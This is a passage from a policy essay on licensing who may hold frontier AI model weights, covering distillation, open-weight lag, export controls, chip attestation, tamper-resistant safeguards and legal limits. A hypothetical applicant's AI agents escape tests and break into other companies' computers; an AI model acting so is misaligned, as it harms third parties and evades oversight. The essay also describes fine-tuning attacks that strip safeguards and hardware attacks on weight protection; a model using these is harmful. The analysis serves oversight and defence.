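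How much the firms gained is even less certain. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, judges that DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost $6 million. But Lambert notes that a model sometimes gets worse after training on another model's answers. The best reasoning models also learn by reinforcement from their own attempts, and developers have to pay for that computing themselves.

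Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these firms depends "in significant part" on American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, denies that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to those models. Ho takes a middle position. He guesses, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill, and some dangerous capabilities may be narrow.

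Anthropic has responded with better detection, stricter identity checks for the types of account that resellers exploit most, and work on making answers less useful for training. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while developers sell access widely. Selling to fewer customers would help, since a campaign of 16 million exchanges would be hard to hide among a hundred vetted organisations. Filters also help, because a student model can't learn from answers the service refuses to give. But filters can't block everything that matters. MiniMax allegedly wanted coding ability, which attackers need and no developer would withhold from its customers.

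### How far open models lag behind

Nobody can say when a thief or a secret project will match a restricted model. But outsiders can measure the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. This lag limits how long a capability can stay restricted, because anyone can get it once an open model has it.

Three organisations have published recent estimates. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a cyber estimate from October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July.

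| Tester | Open model and type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
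| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI did not state the lags in months, so the table gives the intervals between the release dates.

Some of the variation comes from who chose the questions. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, two of which used unpublished questions, it matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and published questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

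The size of the lag also depends on the skill being tested. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on AISI's simulated attacks, which involve dozens of steps, than on its short tasks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI guarded against one error of this kind by running the open weights on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce the developers' scores.

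The trend is also unclear. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four now, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7. Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, have trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

All these estimates measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on a general index. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60, and open developers may need much longer to reach that score. AISI gives a similar warning about the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave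 GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Four months may therefore be too short an estimate for the capabilities most likely to trigger a test of the holder.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A regulator also uses up part of the lag in deciding. If an open model matches the restricted one after L months and choosing the holders takes D months, the choice affects who has the capability for

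L − D

months. Suppose a developer finishes a model on January 1, an equally capable open model appears on May 1, and the regulator approves its holders on April 1. Until April only the developer has the capability. From May everyone can have it. The choice of holders therefore governs sole possession for one month.

If open models lag the frontier by four months and the regulator decides in one, the choice matters for three months. With CAISI's eight-month lag and a three-month decision, it matters for five. A decision that takes longer than the lag does nothing to limit the spread of the capability. The conditions on accidents still matter after open models catch up, because an approved holder's agents can break into someone's network whether or not an open model could do the same.

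The most obvious use for the time is repairing software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic announced Mythos, which suggests that defenders were using AI to find flaws at scale. But finding a flaw protects no one until a fix is written and installed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code, where attackers could use them to locate the flaws, but had not yet sent them to users.

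Slow users therefore lose most of a head start. If a hospital takes 90 days to install an update and the open model arrives after four months, the hospital will by then be protected only against flaws that developers fixed in the first 30 days or so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who makes the same point about tactics, which a ransomware gang can change in a week and a hospital can't. A regulator can get more from the lag by giving early access to companies that update software automatically, and by having hospitals and power companies shorten their testing before the model is ready.

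Four months would achieve less against biological weapons. DNA synthesis companies could tighten their screening of orders in that time. But the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were ready faster than any earlier vaccine for a new disease, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

### The chips needed to run a copy

Anyone with a copy still needs chips to run it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need

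2,800 GB / 141 GB ≈ 19.9

or 20 chips for the weights alone. Moonshot actually released the model mostly at four bits per parameter, in a file of about 1.56 terabytes, which reduces the minimum to 12 chips. H200 servers usually contain eight chips each, so two servers would hold the weights and leave some memory for the requests in progress.

Those 16 chips are about 2% of the roughly 750 that trigger the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1,150 a day. If they produced 2,000 tokens a second together, they could generate 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allows for one simulated attack, in about 14 hours. Compute rules can stop a company from serving millions of customers or a state from running hundreds of thousands of agents, but they can't stop a gang from running one copy.

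The number of chips needed for a given ability also falls with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Even a ten-chip threshold would only delay small users, and it would affect a great many universities and ordinary businesses.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the danger if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the places where they can block something others need. Just Security is more pessimistic and argues that such controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Large supplies of chips fit Khawam's argument well, because few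 companies make them and a data centre full of them is hard to hide. Three other possible chokepoints are less promising.

A government could restrict model weights before they are published. American export rules would only work at that stage, because they don't cover technology that is already freely available, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The US pre-release framework reportedly excludes open models, which Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The US government also has little power over what a Chinese developer publishes in China. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government was considering its own export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. If it adopted them, the supply of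 strong open models would probably shrink more than under any American rule. Restrictions by both governments would be the most effective form of this control, though a developer in a third country could still publish.

Governments can also put pressure on companies that host open models. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the government's Entity List and issuing an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosting helps attackers as well as honest users, because someone who pays per request needs no servers or engineers. AISI estimated that a full simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' own prices, while the Claude models it used for comparison would cost about $85.

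A company that offers an open model as a service can filter requests, check its customers and close accounts, so requiring this would restore some of the safeguards lost when the weights are published. The requirement would be harder to enforce against someone who rents bare machines and installs the weights, because the company renting them out may not know what is running on them. Attackers could also move to a host abroad. Banning Chinese models altogether would do more damage than requiring hosts to filter requests to them. A ban that covered companies' own machines would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to analyse the July intrusion.

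The last possible chokepoint is the supply of updates. A copy of the weights doesn't improve unless someone trains it further, so a developer or its government can threaten to withhold the next model from a holder that breaks its licence. This threat is strong against a company that must keep up with competitors or a state that wants the best defences. It fails against someone who needs the model for one attack, since an old model keeps its abilities. It also weakens as the gap between open-weight and closed models shrinks, because a holder that loses access to closed models can switch to an open one that is only a few months behind. Holders of open weights never depended on the developer's goodwill.

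### Binding weights to particular chips

Several technical projects aim to keep some control over a copy after it leaves the developer. One design encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can use them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. Before the developer releases the weights, the chip signs a report of its identity and the software it is running, a step called attestation. The developer's server checks the signature and sends a decryption key that only this chip can use. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory protected by confidential computing.

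Much of the technology exists. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support attestation and protected memory. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that this protection slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed using such features to enforce rules on AI, but warned that their security needed to improve before anyone relied on them against determined opponents.

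TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, supports that warning. It let someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD processors. It also undermined Nvidia's protection, which depends partly on those processors. The manufacturers do not claim to stop such physical attacks, but a host always has physical access. Binding weights to chips therefore helps against remote thieves, dishonest administrators and hosts that submit to inspection. It is much weaker against a state that seizes the building, and one successful attack is enough to produce an ordinary copy that runs anywhere.

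### Safeguards inside the weights

A published model has no protected chip around it, so any safeguard has to survive in the weights themselves. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) tried to build one by rehearsing the attack during training. The program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes that copy to restore a dangerous ability, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. It looks for weights θ that minimise

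E[H(attack(θ))] + λ × R(θ)

where H is the dangerous ability left after a simulated attack, E is the average over many kinds of attack, R is the loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets how much that loss counts. In the team's own tests, the protection usually survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, at some cost to the model's general ability.

Qi and colleagues then tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack often made the protections fail. This is a basic difficulty for the approach, because the developer has to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for, while someone with a copy can keep trying new ones in private. If an attack works, the developer can't repair that copy.

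Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training text in two stages. They used a list of terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and compared those trained on filtered text with one trained on the unfiltered text.

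The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and did just as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Removing knowledge seems to be a more lasting protection than training a model to withhold it, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of undoing a refusal.

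The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the request, for instance through a search tool. They were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out some of what the filters had removed. Filtering would work poorly against cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it. Filtering also protects the public only if every developer of a leading open model does it, because nobody can filter the training data of a model that people have already downloaded.

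## Combining the criteria into a licence decision

Few technical safeguards survive once someone else controls a copy of the weights, so a regulator has to judge applicants before they receive one. A licence is the usual legal form for such a judgement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for considering licences for frontier AI. It gave three reasons to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model they have released, and models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, and a way to enforce the standards, which could be a supervisor with the power to punish, or licences for deploying models and perhaps for developing them.

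Anderljung and colleagues wrote about developers. A regulator that also licenses other holders has to combine separate judgements about security, accidents, control and abuse, and the rule for combining them can change who gets a copy of the weights.

### Minimum levels or a weighted score

With a weighted score, the regulator gives the applicant a mark mᵢ on each criterion, multiplies it by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

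S = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ

The applicant gets the licence if S reaches the pass mark, so a strength can offset a weakness. With minimum levels, the applicant has to reach a set mark on every criterion. The two invented applicants below show how the choice between these methods affects the decision. Marks are out of 10, and the pass mark for S is 7.

| Criterion | Weight | Minimum | Applicant A | Applicant B |
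|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure handling | 30% | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Accident prevention | 20% | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Stable control | 20% | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Protection against abuse | 20% | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Dispersed control | 10% | none | 9 | 6 |
| **Weighted score** | | | **7.2** | **6.7** |

A regulator using the score would license A, which has excellent governance but weights that are easy to steal, and refuse B. Using minimums instead would reverse both decisions.

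Minimums fit irreversible harm better because a holder has to avoid every kind of disaster, and avoiding one does not undo another. If the yearly or total risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is a product:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

Suppose applicant A has a 50% chance of losing the weights to a thief over the life of the licence, and a 1% chance each of a catastrophic accident, a hostile takeover and serious abuse by insiders. Its chance of avoiding all four is about 49%. Removing the last three risks would raise that only to 50%. If applicant B has a 5% chance of each, its chance of avoiding all four is about 81%.

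*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US standards, energy, defence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. The Department of Energy already sorts nuclear facilities this way.

Minimums have drawbacks. An applicant just below a minimum is refused a licence, however good it is otherwise, and one just above it has no reason to improve. Tests are also sometimes wrong. If each of four tests independently fails a good applicant 10% of the time, about 34% of good applicants will fail at least one. Letting everyone retake failed tests would correct most of these errors, but it would also give weak applicants another chance to pass by luck. An applicant should therefore get a retest only after fixing the problem or when there is evidence that the first test was faulty.

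When the regulator wants only a few holders, a score is still useful for choosing among applicants that have passed every minimum. The regulator should consider dispersed control at this stage, because it depends on who the other holders are and no applicant can meet a minimum for it alone.

### Three applicants for one model

Suppose three applicants ask a regulator for a licence to hold the weights of a model that could significantly help a small group make a known biological weapon. No open model comes close to it in capability, and the regulator has set SL3 as the minimum security level.

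The established developer trained the model and is asking to keep the weights and run them. An outside team with staff logins spent three months trying to take the weights and failed, and the developer noticed each attempt within hours. Its chat service has run for two years without a serious accident. But in the past year its agents twice escaped from tests and broke into other companies' computers. The developer found the first break-in itself and heard about the second from the victim. It has since rewritten its rules for stopping a run, but no outsider has tested them. It also hasn't disclosed how many hours its agents run, so the regulator can't calculate their accident rate.

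The regulator can apply the accident minimum to each activity separately, since refusing a licence outright would make the developer delete a model it knows how to train again. The chat service meets the minimum, so the developer may keep the weights and sell the service. The agents don't meet it, so the developer may not run them with internet access until outside testers have staged harmless violations and watched the night staff stop them in time.

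The second applicant, an allied state's national laboratory, wants a copy of the weights for research on biological defence, partly because it fears that a foreign developer might cut off its access during an epidemic. It has guarded buildings, vetted staff and decades of safe work with pathogens. The country's government has complied when its courts ruled against it. But the laboratory has never run a large model. Its 1,000 clean runs with an older open model are weak evidence about a more capable one. Nobody has tried to steal weights from its network, and it is unclear whether the country's intelligence service could order the staff to hand them over.

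The laboratory hasn't failed any minimum, but it hasn't shown that it meets them, so the regulator shouldn't give it a copy of the weights yet. It should get hosted access for a year and a fixed date for a decision on the weights. It also needs a way to gain the missing experience, or the regulator could refuse it forever for lacking experience it had no chance to get. Its staff could spend the year helping to run the model on the developer's machines and practising attack tests at home with an open model. To address the fear of a cut-off, both the developer and its government should promise a year's notice before ending hosted access.

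The third applicant is a group of eight university researchers who want to test whether fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards. They have published good work on smaller models and have nothing to sell. They need to change the weights and read the numbers inside the model, so an ordinary account wouldn't help them. But they have no security staff, whereas RAND expects at least two dozen at SL3, and their proposal doesn't explain what would happen to the altered models. A weighted score might favour them because they have no accidents on record and their research would benefit everyone, but those strengths wouldn't make the weights harder to steal.

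The regulator should refuse the group a copy of the weights but give it research access on the developer's machines, including fine-tuning. The developer would then be hosting people who are trying to show that its product is unsafe. The regulator can reduce this conflict of interest by making cooperation a condition of the developer's own licence and by letting the group publish without the developer's consent, after a delay of at most 90 days for repairs. The fine-tuned models would stay on the developer's machines until the group deletes them.

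| Applicant | Decision | Lasts | What would trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | Weights and a public service, but no online agents yet | One year | Passing the staged test, another break-in, a late report, a change of control |
| National laboratory | Hosted access | One year | Passing attack tests and accident drills, a coup, an official demand for data about the model's protections |
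| Research group | No copy, but research access on the developer's machines | The project | Obstruction by the developer, an attempt to remove altered weights |

The regulator should reopen all three decisions if an open model matches this one. Refusing the researchers a copy would then protect nobody, although the limits on the developer's agents would still make sense.

### What a fair procedure needs

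The US government's June order against Fable 5 is an example of what to avoid. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the review framework that followed is unpublished, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework.

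Applicants can prepare only if the standards are public. De Mooy suggests publishing the abilities that trigger a review, such as automated hacking, while keeping the detailed tests classified. Secrecy would also make the tests harder to cheat. The same approach works for judging holders. A regulator can publish the requirement that an outside team try and fail to extract the weights, but keep the team's methods of attack secret.

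The regulator also needs a deadline, which can't be much longer than 60 days for a model four months ahead of open ones. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that decisions to block a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible. Reversibility is also a good guide to what should happen if the regulator misses its deadline. Hosted access could begin automatically, because the operator can end it later. No copy of the weights should be released automatically, but the applicant should be able to go straight to court.

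The regulator should tell a refused applicant which minimum requirement it failed and on what evidence. If some of the evidence is secret, a lawyer with a security clearance can challenge it on the applicant's behalf. The appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision. Outsiders also need a way to object to approvals, because a theft or accident would harm them and an approved applicant has no reason to appeal. If only refused applicants can challenge decisions, a regulator that wants to avoid challenges will approve too many applications.

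Licences should expire unless the holder passes new tests. Between renewals, the regulator needs to hear promptly about anything important. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that developers report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research and report material changes within four business days. A licence could set the same timetable for reporting changes in security staff, ownership or the number of copies of the weights.

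Sanctions are the hardest part, because taking away a licence doesn't take away the file. A holder tempted to keep an illegal copy will compare its gain G with the expected penalty, so a fine F deters it only if

q × F > G

where q is the chance of getting caught. If the copy is worth $50 million and q is 10%, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Few small holders could pay that. The regulator can demand a deposit in advance, make named executives personally liable, and cut the offender off from later models and from advanced chips. A state that broke its agreement would be hard to fine at all, but it could lose the same supplies.

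*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can do that after a catastrophe. Sanctions therefore encourage holders to keep meeting the minimum requirements, but they are not a good reason to license someone who doesn't meet them.

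### Free speech in the United States

A US licensing system could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they speak. If publishing weights is speech, requiring developers to get a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in his favour, holding that source code can be a form of expression, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion and did not protect applicants enough. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and never issued another. Mark and Scher (2025) stress in *Governing AI R&D* that the case is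 not binding and that the Ninth Circuit did not extend its reasoning to object code.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees about the weights, because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. EFF, a digital rights group that helped fight the encryption rules, thinks restricting access to models raises the same constitutional concerns. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers, and that a developer's choices about training data and safeguards resemble an editor's. His argument would also apply to a ban on a hosted service.

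Rozenshtein has the better case on the weights themselves, since people rarely publish weights for others to read. But courts could still protect weights as a tool for producing or studying speech. Even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which denies that a chatbot's answers are communications between people, accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. A ban on publishing weights is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Requiring a licence to receive a private copy is less exposed, and a duty to keep the weights secure hardly restricts speech.

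Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that because it is unclear whether weights are speech, lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system rather than wait for the courts. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* quotes his reasoning about the alternative of restricting weights through export controls and defending those controls in court. If the government lost, it would have no way to regulate releases in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in a better law. If it won, officials could restrict models with few checks.

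The Supreme Court set out the standard protections for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court held that such a board must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the board must prove its case, and that the court must decide quickly. A law on weights could follow this closely. The regulator might have 30 days to approve publication or sue, and the court another 60 to rule. The weights would stay private until then, and the regulator would have to prove that the model reaches a published capability level.

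The whole process would take 90 days, which is shorter than the current open-weight lag. But if the regulator misses its deadline on an application to publish, *Freedman* favours the publisher, so an understaffed agency could allow a dangerous model's release by default. Congress might avoid this by arguing that the law targets a model's capabilities rather than any message, since the Court sets looser requirements for content-neutral licensing rules. That argument might fail because the question is unsettled, so giving the agency enough staff would be safer.

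### The need for a statute

Licensing also faces legal obstacles other than free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government with limited legal options for regulating open-weight models. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher think a licensing system would need a new statute for this reason. They also warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Congress could address this by setting the purpose and procedure in the statute and letting the regulator update the technical levels quickly.

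The bills before Congress in 2026 would do less than this. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The AI Incident Reporting Act, sponsored by Representative Nate Moran, a Republican, selects models by capability, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* notes, and would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Both bills would give officials better evidence for judging holders, but neither centres on a licence to hold weights.

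Even disclosure rules are challenged in court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Lawfare reports that xAI has appealed and that the judge thought the company might eventually win.

Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate and, if President Trump vetoes it, 67 there and 290 in the House. Overriding a veto would therefore take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

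Wiblin doubts that a strong general AI law can clear that barrier soon. He thinks a requirement to protect weights from foreign theft might, because members of both parties dislike the idea of China stealing them. The minimum security requirement is the part of a licence least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, so it would be a sensible place for Congress to begin.

### Who could decide

A ministry can act within hours and use secret intelligence, but it may want the model for itself or want to punish a developer that has refused it something, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that governments will take more control of frontier AI for real security reasons, but he warns against leaving that control to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". A ministry should be able to act alone only in emergencies, and its decision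 should expire after a few days unless someone else confirms it.

An independent regulator is better placed to publish reasons and treat applicants alike. In the United States, such a regulator would now be less independent than it would once have been. The Supreme Court's 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal, but according to Mowshowitz's July post, that precedent is gone. A president who can dismiss the commissioners can pressure them over their decisions. Fixed standards and quick access to the courts would then matter more than the agency's formal status.

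In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to any single licensing body. He thinks frontier AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to understand, and that industry and its opponents would both lobby the agency. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a general technology. His first point is strong against an agency that approves every use of AI, but weaker against one that only decides who may hold a few dangerous models, because other regulators already handle theft, accidents and takeovers. His worry about concentrated power applies to both kinds of agency.

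Ball would leave much of the checking to private firms, which can hire experts faster than a government and can compete with one another. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. This is more plausible for a training run in a large data centre than for a hidden copy of the weights on a drive.

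Auditors also depend on whoever pays them. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Private auditors can test a holder's defences, but the regulator should choose them, pay them from a levy on all holders and make the final decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further and proposes stationing dedicated examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. They would see problems sooner than a yearly auditor, though they might come to sympathise with the people they work with every day.

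An international agency would be the hardest for one government to control. In his paper on four institutions for frontier AI, Belfield proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor national regulators and certify those that meet a common standard. A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar states without a certified regulator from importing advanced chips.

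This gives states a reason to join and avoids asking an international body to judge every company. But the penalty works only while a few countries control the supply of chips, and would do little to a state that makes enough of its own. The agency's inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and still miss a copy of the weights. Negotiating the treaty could also take years. For now, a national regulator is the most realistic choice, and allied regulators could begin by accepting each other's attack tests.

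### The incumbency objection

Whoever decides will need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that already hold the weights. Critics fear that these companies will write criteria that only they can meet.

There are grounds to suspect the motives of AI companies that call for regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, published two months later, had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for a federal system, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, of opposing a ban on open models while asking for rules that would make those models useless. None of this proves that the proposed rules are wrong, because a company can profit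 from a rule that also protects the public.

The problem can arise without bad faith. An SL3 security team might cost $12 million a year, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $60 billion and 24% for one earning $50 million.

One reply is to vary the duties with the risk. A small company whose models fall below the dangerous capability levels would need no licence, and a company that only uses a restricted model through a service wouldn't have to meet SL3. This answers the objection for most small companies, but not for the few that want to hold a dangerous model, because thieves would try just as hard to steal it from a small company. Those companies could share a protected site. Ten of them would pay $1.2 million each for one security team, but a thief who got in could take ten models.

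Outside standard-setters can also help. RAND had no model to sell when it developed its security levels, although it interviewed people from AI companies. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the security it recommends for the industry at CB-2, so it can hardly have recommended that standard because it already met it. But companies that can't meet a standard may press for a weaker one. A regulator therefore has to watch for rules that are too easy for established companies as well as rules that are too hard for newcomers. It can ask what attack or accident each requirement is meant to prevent, and let applicants meet the requirement by other means. Outside standard-setters will still depend on developers for much of their evidence.

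A third idea is to make holders share the benefits. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Newcomers would get good models to build on. The paper acknowledges that only a narrow range of models would be both safe enough to publish and good enough to compete with Chinese ones. The proposal would also leave the strongest models, and the power that comes with them, in the hands of their current holders.

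Having no formal rules wouldn't remove the advantage of established companies, and it would leave newcomers with no published criteria to challenge. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi reports that the White House refused to let Anthropic give Mythos Preview to more companies in spring 2026. He cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thinks such informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections.

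The three replies mostly answer the objection for companies that build on AI, but only partly for would-be rivals at the frontier. Congress could write the licensing law so that the criteria lapse after three years unless it renews them. Before the renewal vote, the regulator would publish how many newcomers applied, how many it refused and which minimum each refused applicant failed to meet. If nearly all of them could not afford the required security, Congress could pay for a shared site.
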